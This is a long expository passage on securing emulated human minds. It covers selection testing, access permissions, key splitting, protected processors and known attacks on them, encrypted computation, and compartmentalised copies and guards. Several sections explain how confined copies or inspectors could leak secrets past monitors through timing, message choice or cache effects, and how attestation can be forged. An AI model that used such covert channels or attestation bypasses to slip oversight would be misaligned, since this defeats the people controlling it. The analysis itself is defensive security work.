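The National Research Council draws a similar distinction between consistency and accuracy in lie-detector tests. Examiners who all learn the same faulty scoring rule will agree more often, but they will make the same errors. Copies of one accountant could likewise give very consistent answers to a badly designed test.

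An operator would learn more by varying the tests than by testing more copies. It could use different kinds of temptation, emulation states saved on different days, and teams of testers who don't see each other's plans. It could also examine how the person behaved at work years before anyone thought of scanning them.

### Changes after the test

No test before the scan can show how someone will react to waking up as an emulation. A volunteer may have accepted the idea for years and still be horrified to learn that their body is dead and that a company controls everything they see. Testing therefore has to continue after the scan and after job training, because a test of an earlier saved state does not cover what the emulation has learned since.

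Shulman accepts that copies' values might change with experience, and suggests ending each copy before this can happen. A copy that keeps working would need new tests. The operator could save its state every few months and test copies made from each save, but might still miss a change that began a week after the save.

Testing the original person also helps only if the emulation closely resembles them. Feygin and colleagues assume the emulation would at first be indistinguishable from the original, so their selection criteria depend on a level of accuracy that nobody has achieved. A faulty emulation might behave like someone who was drunk or insane, according to the 2026 essay that estimated an emulation's running costs. A subtler loss of caution, which an interview might miss, could be more dangerous.

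An operator could look for such errors by giving the same tests to the person twice before the scan, some weeks apart, and then to the emulation. People don't answer identically each time, so the person's two sets of results would show how much variation to expect. If the emulation differed from the person by much more than this, the operator should not give it access to money. The operator should also repeat the comparison after a few weeks, in case the emulation's learning rules are faulty.

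### Emulations compared with AI

Some people hope that copies of trusted humans could do work that is too sensitive for AI. The same 2026 essay gives several reasons for doubt. It argues that researchers can see much more of what goes on inside a language model than inside a human mind, and that they will have put far more effort into designing and testing AI by the time emulations exist. Humans are also not always trustworthy, and even a perfect emulation would face circumstances no human has experienced.

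An emulation's operator could record everything that happened in its simulated brain, just as AI researchers can record what happens inside a model. But AI researchers would understand their recordings better and have more freedom to experiment. They can train many versions of a model and compare them, whereas few people would agree to let researchers alter thousands of copies of their mind to find out what makes them honest.

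The case for emulations is that human motives are at least familiar, since employers, courts and families have long dealt with greed, shame and loyalty. A 50-year-old candidate also has decades of past behaviour to examine, much of it from before they had any reason to impress a selection committee. An AI, by contrast, could answer every question as an honest accountant would, but for reasons its developers do not understand.

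This argument is strongest for an accurate emulation doing work that the original person did for years. It weakens as the emulation's life becomes less like the original's. The accountant may have stayed honest partly because of colleagues who would notice a theft, a family to support and the risk of prison, and an emulation might have none of these. Criminals are also familiar with human motives, and could use methods on an emulated accountant that have worked on people for centuries.

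## Controlling who can read, copy, run or alter an emulation

Even if an emulated accountant is loyal, a backup technician could copy them or an engineer could edit them. An operator therefore needs access control, the rules and mechanisms that determine who may read, copy, run or alter an emulation. Most of the mechanisms already exist, and engineers have measured their overhead on AI models. Nobody has used them to protect an emulated mind, so any claim about how they would work for one is untested.

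### Five separate permissions

On an ordinary server, an administrator who can read a file can usually also copy, change and run it. An emulation's operator should separate these four permissions and add a fifth for talking to the emulation, which includes controlling everything it sees and hears.

| Permission | What the holder can do | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Examine memories or brain activity directly | Nobody by default; an examiner for a limited time, if the accountant and several others agree |
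| Copy | Make saved states, or let a second copy run | Backup software, for encrypted files only; the accountant and several others jointly, for second copies |
| Run | Start, pause, restart and set the speed | Operations staff, who cannot see inside |
| Alter | Change the stored mind or the software that runs it | Engineers who propose a change, with separate reviewers who approve it |
| Talk | Send messages and control the senses | Colleagues and customers, through a gateway that shows who is speaking |

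Giving one person two of these permissions creates new risks. A supervisor who can only talk to the accountant gets one attempt at each lie, and the accountant remembers it, but someone who can also run the accountant can restart them after each failed lie, as a thief would with a stolen copy. Someone who can read and talk might ask for a password and find it in the accountant's brain activity, even if the accountant refuses to say it. Someone who can run and alter could change the accountant's loyalties by trial and error, as in Hanson's 1994 essay.

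Permission to alter an emulation is the most dangerous permission on its own, because an engineer who made an emulated accountant eager to please could then ask it for everything else. This permission also has to cover software updates, since a new version of the program that calculates how synapses change could reshape the accountant over a month without anyone editing the stored mind.

Only the operator's own machines enforce these rules. Anyone who takes an unencrypted saved state to other computers has all five permissions there, so the operator has to encrypt saved states.

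### Encrypting saved states and splitting the key

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, which is about 32 bytes long, can recover it. Encrypting even a file as large as an emulation takes little computation. A single processor core can encrypt up to about 13.9 gigabytes a second, so a 4-petabyte saved state would take one core about 80 hours, or 1,000 cores about five minutes. A technician who stole the encrypted drives without the key would be unable to read the saved state.

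The operator now has to guard 32 bytes instead of 4 petabytes, but those bytes are much easier to steal. One remedy is to split the key among n people so that any k of them can rebuild it. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The operator picks a random number, say 3, and draws the line

y = 7 + 3x.

The three holders receive the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. The first and third holders can work out that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so its height at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7. A holder with only one point learns nothing useful, because lines through that point can cross x = 0 at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so that one share reveals nothing at all. To require three holders instead of two, the operator replaces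 the line with a curve that takes three points to determine.

Even experts can choose k badly. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) describes how the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, had to cancel its election. Counting the votes required all three parts of a key, each held by a different trustee, and one trustee lost his part. The association decided to vote again with a key that any two of the three trustees could rebuild. This allows two trustees to collude, which the old rule prevented, so one of the blog's readers recommended requiring three of five trustees.

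The table compares these arrangements, assuming that holders act independently and that each has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing their share and a 1 per cent chance of selling it.

| Shares needed | Chance of losing the key | Chance that enough holders sell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

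Real holders would do worse than this if they shared an employer or a weakness. Losing a key would also be far more serious than it was for the cryptographers, who could hold another election, because nobody could rescan a brain that the first scan had destroyed.

Split keys also make deletion easier. If an operator wants to delete an old saved state but suspects that copies exist elsewhere, three of the five holders can destroy their shares. No one can then decrypt the copies unless someone has already rebuilt the key and kept it.

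### Protected processors and attestation

An ordinary processor has to decrypt the accountant to run them, and whoever administers the machine could then read the whole mind from its memory. A protected processor, which engineers call a trusted execution environment, keeps a program's memory encrypted with keys that the administrators never have. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the hardware also detects tampering with the memory and provides attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software the computer is running.

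An operator could use these properties to start the accountant as follows:

1. The operator loads the emulation software, without the accountant, into the protected processor.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software, a number that would change if anyone altered a single line, and signs it with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. Each key-holder checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the fingerprint against the version that the reviewers approved.
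4. If both match, the key-holders send their shares through an encrypted connection that ends inside the processor.
5. The processor rebuilds the key, decrypts the saved state and starts the accountant. It encrypts any new saved state before letting it out.

The closest existing plan is for AI models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), named after the highest of RAND's five security levels, would restrict the chips that hold a model to running code with an approved signature. Data would arrive encrypted, and the chips would encrypt it again before the rest of the machine could access it.

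This arrangement gives the key-holders some control over copying. Anyone can duplicate an encrypted file, but the duplicate cannot run until the key-holders release their shares again. The key-holders can therefore count how many copies of the accountant are running, as long as the approved software never passes the key on or starts a second copy itself.

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If the reviewers had overlooked a hidden command for exporting memories, the fingerprint would still match. Even with attestation, the operator could pause the machine or pass on a message from someone posing as a finance director.

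Protected processors slow well-configured AI models only slightly. Asad and Grunseid ran models on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, with the protection on and off. Well-configured models lost about 1 to 3 per cent of their speed when answering questions and 10 to 13 per cent during training, while badly configured ones lost 30 to 40 per cent. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports losses of 4 to 8 per cent on the older H100. For an emulation that costs $40,000 an hour to run, a 3 per cent loss would add about $1,200 an hour and a 13 per cent loss about $6,000.

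An emulation would probably be at the high end of this range or above it, because its chips would have to exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. Asad and Grunseid found that the protection slows communication but hardly affects calculation. Each new command to a protected chip took about 12 microseconds longer. If the emulation needed one command for each tenth-of-a-millisecond step, this would add 12 per cent at human speed and 60 per cent at five times human speed. Bundling commands removes most of the delay, and in one synthetic test it cut the slowdown from 141 per cent to 4 per cent. But these tests used a single machine, and 20,000 chips would fill 2,500 machines.

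### Attackers who can open the machine

Protected processors work best against people who reach the machine through a network. In 2025 researchers published two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from leading protected processors through a device attached to the machine. Intel (2025) responded that its protection still does not cover such physical attacks. SecurityWeek reports that AMD took the same position, and that the TEE.fail researchers also broke the attestation of Nvidia's chips. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that a real fix would require new memory-encryption hardware, and considers it unrealistic to wait for one as of 2026.

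Attackers do not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone was enough to extract the root secret behind attestation from one older generation of AMD processors.

An operator with a stolen attestation secret could make an ordinary computer look like a protected one. The key-holders would accept the forged proof and release their shares to a machine that recorded everything. The manufacturer could later replace the secret, but a single success would already have given the operator the accountant's memories.

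Attestation also does not show whose building a machine is in, so an attacker could pass off a computer in a garage as one in a guarded data centre. Sakurai proposes that the organisation running the data centre sign a certificate for each processor's unique serial number. Checking the certificate adds about five milliseconds. The certificates would stop an outsider from impersonating the data centre, but Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who, like the accountant's operator, have physical access to the organisation's own machines.

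The operator is the hardest attacker to stop because it can choose the hardware, open it in private and try again if something breaks. A partial defence is to have one company manage the emulation and another own the building. The managers could not attach anything to the machines, and the owners would have no approved way to start the emulation. Either company could still bribe the other's staff, so the building would need its own defences. The SL5 standard calls for entrances with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person, and for shielded racks that keep radio signals from leaking out.

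### Sealed hardware and narrow exits

Some machines destroy their secrets when someone opens them. Sensors in the casing detect drilling or cutting, and a circuit then wipes the keys. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes further options, such as blowing fuses to disable the chip. A machine can also derive its key from tiny physical irregularities in the casing, so anyone who cuts through the casing changes the irregularities and loses the key.

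Such hardware is rare. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) counts four devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for these enclosures. Their makers publish little about how they work, and the paper suggests that attackers have a bigger advantage in hardware security than in cryptography. A sealed box is also hard to cool, and 20,000 H100s can give off about 14 megawatts of heat. An operator could more easily seal a small device that holds only a share of the key, which would protect saved states but not the running accountant.

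Irregularities in a chip can also tie a saved state to one machine. *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021), from the newsletter Dragonsphere Report, suggests that such hardware could prevent copying, though its author admits to only a modest computing education. If the accountant's key existed only in one chip's irregularities, a copied file would be useless on any other machine. The original file would also become useless if that chip failed, and the paper on verifying AI development assumes that AI chips last about three years.

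RAND recommends limits on outgoing data for AI models. These limits are simpler to build, and they could be much stricter for an emulation. The accountant needs to send only text and speech, for which a connection of 100 kilobits a second is enough. At that speed, sending out a saved state would take ten years even if it were compressed to a thousandth of its size. Backups need a much faster connection, which should carry only encrypted data and connect only to storage.

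### Can an emulation know that it has privacy?

These mechanisms reassure outsiders, but the emulation itself has the most at stake. In *Verifying Privacy as an Upload/AI?*, Witham (1993) asked two internet mailing lists whether a process running in a computer could ever verify that it had privacy. Witham found the question tough even under generous assumptions, including strong cryptography, tamper-proof computers and operating systems with proven barriers between programs.

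An attestation can't show the emulated accountant that they are running on a protected computer, because the operator controls their senses and can display "verified" whether or not it is true. Even if the accountant had memorised the manufacturer's public key before the scan and could check the signature by mental arithmetic, however many years that took, the operator could run them on an ordinary computer and show them a genuine proof from a protected one.

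An outside verifier can defeat this trick by agreeing on a secret known only to it and the processor, but the accountant cannot, because an operator who can read the accountant's mind knows every secret they think of. An operator who could alter the accountant's mind could make them feel certain without the trick.

Witham also suggested assuming that the process could download itself into a robot with enough computing power to run it. The robot could then walk around the data centre and look at the machine. But the accountant could not tell whether they were in the robot or in a simulation of one.

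An emulation therefore seems unable to verify its privacy from the inside if it trusts nothing else. It can only reason about what happened before it woke up. If the accountant's saved state has never existed unencrypted outside a protected processor, then being awake suggests that the key-holders approved the machine. But the accountant cannot check whether the state was always protected this way. If a thief once obtained the key, or an unencrypted file from the original scan, the stolen copy would have the same memories and reassure itself with the same argument.

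Witham also asked whether a person could be secure even if an enemy could copy them and torture the copy. One suggested assumption was that nobody could decode memorised secrets from a recording of an upload's memory. This would not be enough, because an enemy who can run the copy can ask it for the secrets.

### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, would hide a mind even from an operator who had opened every machine. As a toy example, the owner of the data hides the number 4 by adding a secret 100, and hides 5 by adding a secret 200. A computer given only 104 and 205 adds them to get 309, and the owner subtracts 300 to get 9. Real schemes can also multiply, and enough additions and multiplications can approximate any calculation that an emulation needs.

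The technique is slow partly because an encrypted number can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the computer must refresh it. In Kanpak and Unat's system (*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, 2026), one refresh takes 368 milliseconds on an H100, about 1,000 times longer than a multiplication. The computer also cannot take shortcuts that depend on the data. An ordinary emulation could skip silent neurons, but an encrypted one would have to do the same work for every neuron at every step because the computer could not see which ones had fired.

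Recent measurements on language models give a rough idea of how much encryption slows computation. In *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the model Llama-3-8B took 241 seconds to read an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, or word fragments, on one B200 chip, compared with 0.02 seconds without encryption. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds for an encrypted prompt of about the same length on one H100 chip. *Cerium* gives an unencrypted time of 0.03 seconds on the H100, so encryption made the task roughly 3,000 times slower on that chip.

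A language model reads a prompt in a single pass, but an emulation would run in a loop, with each state determining the next. Kanpak and Unat built the first system of this kind to run such a loop for a language model entirely on a GPU server. It takes 544 seconds to produce each token with GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. Without encryption, each token takes a few milliseconds, so the slowdown is on the order of 100,000 times.

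The table applies these slowdowns to an emulation that costs $40,000 an hour at human speed.

| Source of the slowdown | Slowdown | Time for one second of thought | Cost of one hour of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | 3,000 times | 50 minutes | $120 million |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | 12,000 times | 3 hours 20 minutes | $480 million |
| Kanpak and Unat | 100,000 times | 28 hours | $4 billion |

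Even these figures are probably too low, because all three systems encrypt the user's data but leave the model's weights readable. An emulation's synapses are its equivalent of weights, and they store the memories that the encryption is supposed to hide. Encrypting them too would require more computation and far more computer memory. In Jayashankar and colleagues' system, Llama's weights grew from about 16 gigabytes to 112 terabytes, and a compression method that works only on readable weights reduced this to 982 gigabytes. At the same ratios, a 4-petabyte emulation would take up about 240 petabytes with the compression and 28,000 petabytes without it.

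The slowdown from encryption is shrinking quickly. In a 2025 paper, an encrypted run of BERT, an older language model, took 602 seconds on one A100 chip, and You et al. cut this to 24.6 seconds. New hardware may also help. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel's Heracles chip performs the underlying operations 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor. Graphics chips are already much faster than such processors at this work, so the gain over the systems in the table would be smaller. An encrypted emulation that could work at normal human speed is still a long way off.

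Encryption would also leave the operator with considerable power. As Jayashankar and colleagues point out, it keeps data confidential but does not guarantee that the computer does the calculation correctly. An operator could still copy the encrypted accountant and run or stop the copies. It could also feed them sensations of its choosing, because anyone can add known numbers to an encrypted calculation. The operator could still torture a copy, but could not get a password that way because it could not read the answer. Someone also has to hold the key that turns the accountant's decisions into readable payments, and that person could read the entire mind if the operator gave them the encrypted version.

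Philosophers disagree about whether an encrypted emulation could be conscious, and so whether it could be tortured. *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, by the blogger jessicata (2025), develops a thought experiment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It argues that if an ordinary emulation is conscious, an encrypted one with its key nearby should be too, because decrypting the results would reveal a person's thoughts, which must have come from somewhere. Moving the key a centimetre away, moving it a light year away or destroying it should make no difference. Someone could reject the first step by holding that consciousness requires a particular physical material, or a later step by holding that it depends on the key being available. If the argument is right, an inspector could examine every part of a computer and still not know whether it contained a suffering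 mind.

### A veto over copying, and self-erasure

An emulated person might want some control that does not depend on their operator's goodwill. Prisco (2012), in *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading*, wants any upload of himself to have strong encryption, a location-finder and "a self-erase function in case it gets stolen". The essay quotes the writer Nigel Seel, who compares an upload to money that customers trust a bank to protect. The comparison understates the risk, because a bank can repay stolen money but an institution holding an upload cannot take back a copied mind.

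The operator could give the accountant a veto over copying by splitting the key into two halves and requiring both. The accountant would control one half, and any three of five other holders could rebuild the second. The accountant should not memorise their half, because every copy would then know it and could authorise more copies. A sealed device could keep it instead, but the accountant's instructions to the device would pass through the operator's machines, and the operator could forge the accountant's approval if those machines were not protected.

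An operator could also get a genuine yes by restarting the accountant after every refusal, just as a thief could rehearse lies on a stolen copy. If each request had a 5 per cent chance of success, 60 requests would have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one yes. The other key-holders should therefore record each request themselves and let a refusal stand for perhaps a year. A waiting period before any yes takes effect would also help against criminals who threaten the accountant, because it would give the accountant time to tell someone.

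A veto can also prevent the person it protects from being restarted. If the accountant's computer failed, only saved states would remain, and a saved state cannot consent to a restart. The accountant could agree in advance that the other holders may restart one copy after a failure. They would then need good evidence that the first copy had stopped, since someone could easily get a second copy by falsely reporting a crash.

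Self-erasure does not work if it relies on ordinary software, because a thief who controls the computer can copy the emulation's file before running it, remove the erasing code and disconnect the machine from the network. Disconnecting it would also stop the emulation from reporting its location. Erasure can work only if the hardware holds a key that the thief does not yet have and destroys it before the thief can extract it.

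Accidents would then be a bigger danger than theft. If an emulation ran on 2,500 sealed machines and each gave one false alarm every 1,000 years, the emulation would average 2.5 false alarms a year. A clumsy repair could kill the accountant if the machines held the only key, and a criminal could demand a ransom by threatening to shake the racks.

In a safer design, an alarm wipes only the local key, while the other holders keep their shares elsewhere. The accountant could restart on new machines from the last saved state, losing perhaps five minutes of experience. A person who would rather be erased than run by a thief could leave instructions for the holders to destroy their shares after a confirmed theft. The decision would take several people and some time, which makes accidents and blackmail less likely. But the delay would also give a thief time to bribe the holders, and destroying the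 shares would not affect a copy the thief had already decrypted.

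## Dividing knowledge and power among people and copies

If rebuilding a key takes three of five people, none of them can misuse it alone. Compartmentalisation extends this idea to a whole organisation by dividing knowledge and powers so that one compromised person or emulation can do only limited harm. Armies, banks and intelligence agencies have long used two forms of it.

### Need-to-know and the two-person rule

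Under a need-to-know rule, people see a secret only if their work requires it, however trustworthy they are. During the Second World War, thousands of young women at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, watched dials on machines that enriched uranium. Most learned what the uranium was for only after the bomb fell on Hiroshima, so a spy among them could have described the dials but would probably not have known about the bomb. Similarly, the emulated accountant does not need to know where the company keeps its backups, and a backup technician does not need to know whom the accountant talks to.

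Need-to-know rules can also hide a crime. A clerk who sees only one department's invoices cannot notice that the same fake supplier has billed three departments. The 9/11 Commission partly blamed such rules for American agencies' failure to combine what they knew, and urged the agencies to share more.

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to carry out a dangerous act together, each understanding it well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In American missile launch centres, two officers had to turn keys at the same moment, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computers for the National Security Agency, leaked its files. The agency's director then announced a two-person rule for administrators.

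The company could likewise require a second accountant to approve any payment above $100,000. The second accountant might refuse to join a theft or not believe the fake finance director who fooled the first. The rule does little if the second accountant approves everything without looking, or if criminals coerce both, as the Northern Bank robbers did.

### Copies that end before they can leak anything

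An employee who learns a secret usually remembers it, but a company could let a copy of an emulation learn a secret, use it and then end. Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work in an emulation economy. They would start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by its close, many after only about an hour. The blog Slate Star Codex quotes one reason from Hanson's book. Mental fatigue reduces performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute, so people need a break every hour or two. A company could replace a tired copy with a rested one.

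Hanson argues for short-lived copies mainly because they cut costs by a factor of two or three, but he also expects them to protect privacy in counselling, auditing and law enforcement. A police copy could search someone's private files and report only the crimes it found. The accountant could likewise make a copy at nine o'clock that would open a list of customers' bank details, check 50 payments against it and end at ten. A criminal who later tricked, bribed or threatened the original accountant could not get the list, because the original would never have seen it.

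This works only if the operator ends the copy and keeps no saved state made after nine o'clock. The copy's report must also be too short to hide the list in. Ending the copy also raises a moral question, separate from whether it keeps the secret.

### An audit inside a safe

Hanson takes the idea furthest in *Bits Of Secrets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Two people who want to settle a question without sharing a secret each put a copy of themselves into the same isolated computer, which *The Age of Em* calls a safe. The copies talk freely, one of them answers yes or no, and the computer erases everything except that answer.

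Suppose a bank wants to know whether the company has paid any bribes before it will lend the company money. The accountant's ledger would settle the matter, but it also reveals which rival the company is secretly planning to buy. An audit in a safe could go as follows:

1. The bank and the company agree on one question, such as whether every payment above $10,000 has a genuine invoice.
2. A copy of the accountant, a copy of the bank's auditor and the full ledger go into the safe.
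3. The auditor's copy reads the ledger and questions the accountant's copy for exactly four hours.
4. The safe sends out the auditor's answer and erases the rest.

The original auditor learns nothing about the rival but has good reason to trust the answer, because it comes from someone with the same training and suspicions.

Hanson points out several ways information could still leak. If the conversation could end early, its length might carry a message. If the copies looked things up and the computer cached recently used files, outsiders could infer what the copies had read from which files now loaded faster. Even asking for a safe suggests that someone has something to hide. Hanson therefore recommends a standard running time, a standard set of sources that nobody outside can watch the copies use, and a single yes-or-no answer.

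A dishonest auditor could learn a secret over many audits even if each audit returns only a yes or no. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, and each answer can halve the number that remain, so 20 answers are enough to find the code (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). If the auditor's copy could also choose to stop at any of 16 different times, each audit would have 32 possible outcomes instead of two, and four audits would be enough. The company should therefore limit the number of audits as well as the length of each answer, and keep codes and keys out of the safe.

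The accountant's copy might also threaten the auditor's copy, for example by revealing a plan to hurt the auditor if the answer is no. Hanson suggests adding an independent judge who is hard to hurt and can declare the result void. With the judge, the safe would run three emulations for four hours, which would cost $480,000 at early prices. Hanson would save money by letting people bet on what each safe would return and running only a small percentage of the safes.

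A lie would be harder for the judge to notice than a threat. The auditor's copy is erased before it can check anything outside the safe, which also destroys the evidence that anyone lied to it. The safe should therefore contain the original invoices and bank records, so that the auditor does not have to take the accountant's word for anything important.

### Replacing each worker with a fresh copy

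Shulman would apply the same principle to whole workforces, replacing each copy after a short period of work with a fresh copy of the same tested saved state. This would be a strong defence against slow manipulation, because a criminal who tried to build trust before cheating, like the adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game, would have to start again with each new copy.

But because each restart also erases the memory of failed frauds, a criminal could try a new lie every day on someone who had never heard from them before. If each lie had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one would work in a year of 250 working days with a probability of

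1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

An attacker normally needs a stolen copy to get so many attempts, but here the company itself would provide them. The company could reduce the danger by giving each morning's copy a summary of recent suspicious messages. Whoever wrote the summary would have great influence over the accountant, so the two-person rule should apply to the summary too.

### How often two guards fail together

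Suppose two emulated guards must both approve each large payment, and a particular attack has a 1 per cent chance of fooling each guard. If the guards' failures were independent, the attack would fool both only once in 10,000 attempts, but it would fool two copies of the same person much more often.

Engineers who study nuclear reactors have the same problem with backup pumps, which may fail together because of a shared design fault or the same flood. A standard formula assumes that a fraction β (beta) of each guard's failures come from a cause that affects both, while the rest are independent. If p is the chance that one guard fails, then

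risk that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidence. With p = 1 per cent and β = 0.1, the risk is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, about 11 times the risk for independent guards. The last column of the table adds a third guard, which changes the exponent in the second term from 2 to 3.

| β | Chance that two guards both fail | Compared with independent guards | Chance that three guards all fail |
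|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | Same | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 925 | 11 times | 1 in 999 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 199 | 50 times | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 times | 1 in 100 |

If β is 1, the second guard adds nothing. Even if β is 0.1, a third guard adds almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. A company worried about its two copies of the accountant would therefore waste money by adding eight more.

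These values of β are illustrative, since nobody has copies of a person to measure. An operator that had some could expose pairs of them to the same fake frauds and count how often both fell for one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does something similar with AI models. It asks each model the same questions several times, then divides the number of pairings in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. If r is the equivalent fraction for two guards and failures are rare, then

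β ≈ 2r ÷ (1 + r).

If both guards failed in a third of the cases where either did, β would be about 0.5.

The measurement would need many tests. With p at 1 per cent and β at 0.5, at least one guard would fail in about 30 of 2,000 paired tests, and both would fail in about ten of these 30. At 14 minutes a test, the 2,000 tests would cost about $37 million at early prices, or $37,000 if running costs fell a thousandfold.

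### How alike a person's mistakes are

Psychologists have studied a related question by giving people the same problem more than once. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) had 113 people judge whether the two photographs in each of 80 pairs showed the same person, repeating the task three times in one session. Averaging one person's three answers gave better results than a single answer, so people don't simply repeat their mistakes. Averaging answers from three different people helped more.

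Carragher and Hancock also describe an earlier experiment in which people judged the same 200 pairs on three consecutive days. They were right about 90 per cent of the time each day, but they judged only 80 to 85 per cent of pairs correctly on both of the first two days. These rough figures mean that they got the same pair wrong on both days between 0 and 5 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if their errors had been independent. In the formula, 5 per cent corresponds to a β of about 0.5. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who must rely on copies, but a person's judgements of unfamiliar faces may vary more from day to day than their responses to a threat or a plea for help.

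Training could make copies more alike. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021) reports experiments in which people briefly saw between 50 and 100 asterisks and estimated how many there were. Untrained people could improve their accuracy by averaging several of their own guesses. After 12 practice trials with feedback, people were much more accurate but gave nearly the same answer every time, so averaging their own guesses no longer helped, though consulting others still did. An emulated accountant would be highly trained before the company made any copies, so the copies' remaining errors might be especially similar.

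Copies might become more independent as their experiences diverged, but the human evidence is mixed. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which people's second guesses at general knowledge questions improved accuracy more when made three weeks after the first. Carragher and Hancock spread their test over three weeks in a second experiment and found no extra benefit.

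### Guards from different lineages

Choosing guards from different lineages, who have different childhoods, fears and friends, should help, but even unrelated people make some of the same mistakes. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. For rare failures, a correlation of that size has about the same effect as an equal β. If failures to resist fraud were similarly correlated, two unrelated guards would both fail 11 to 31 times as often as if their failures were independent. The one-in-10,000 figure is therefore probably too optimistic for any pair of guards, human or emulated.

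AI models show that systems from different makers can have similar faults. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

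Voting does not solve this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the others often outvoted it.

Language models have largely learned from the same text, but emulated people would not have. Even so, guards from different lineages might all be reluctant to refuse a superior if every company selected the agreeable, hard-working people whom Hanson expects competition to favour. An operator should therefore test guards in pairs and choose a pair whose members fail on different attacks, even if the guards in another pair score better individually.

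Different lineages would also share anything the operator supplied to all of them. An attacker who corrupted the emulation software could alter every guard running on it, and one who controlled the building's network could impersonate the director to all of them.

### Teams of humans and emulations

A human guard does not have those shared weaknesses. Nobody can pause a human, edit their memories or replace everything they see. If the guard has never been scanned, a thief has no copy to rehearse an attack on.

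This last advantage could be decisive. In the earlier case where one lie in 100 always works, a thief who rehearsed 300 lies on a stolen copy had a 95 per cent chance of fooling the original. Now suppose the thief must fool two guards and may tell each a different lie. The table assumes that humans and guards from different lineages fail independently of the accountant.

| Second guard | Chance that the thief fools both |
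|---|---|
| Another copy of the accountant | 95% |
| A different lineage, whose saved state the thief has also stolen | 90% |
| A different lineage, whose saved state is safe | About 1% |
| A human whom nobody has scanned | About 1% |

Using guards from different lineages therefore adds little protection if the company keeps both guards' saved states in the same place. Storing those states with separate operators, under separate keys, would improve security more than finding guards with very different personalities.

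Humans are slow. If each check takes ten minutes, a person can approve 48 payments in an eight-hour day. An emulated accountant running at five times human speed would experience each check as a 50-minute wait. The company would probably have to reserve human approval for its largest payments. Humans also have families whom criminals can take hostage, which is a reason to keep an emulation on the team.

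### Inspectors who do not trust each other

Shulman proposes a more elaborate arrangement for two states that want to limit a dangerous technology but do not trust each other. Each state's government consists of copies from a different lineage. Inspectors from both lineages work in joint teams inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and they examine all incoming sensory data together. Each inspector can independently warn the outside world if the other side cheats.

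Each state would also worry that the inspectors might be spies. Shulman would allow them to send only short, public messages, which leave little room for codes, and would regularly return them to saved states so that they forgot what they had seen. But if inspectors could choose one of 16 standard messages each week, they could still send up to 208 bits in a year, enough for several passwords. Returning them to saved states makes this harder because a fresh copy would not remember which part of the secret came next, though it could work this out from the public record if it had agreed on a scheme before the state was saved.

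The company could use a smaller version of this scheme, with one guard working for the company and another for its insurer. The guards would have different weaknesses and also different interests, because the insurer loses money if its guard misses a theft. But if either guard can raise the alarm alone, a criminal who could not persuade both to release a payment might persuade one to raise false alarms and stop every payment, then demand money to end the disruption. A false alarm between hostile states could be far more dangerous.

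### Shulman and Hanson on loyal groups of copies

Shulman thinks groups of copies might need much less outside policing. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could save an emulation at its most alert, copy that state for every short task and delete each copy afterwards, which might make the group several times more productive. Selfish emulations would try to escape deletion, so superorganisms could drive them out of work in a competitive market.

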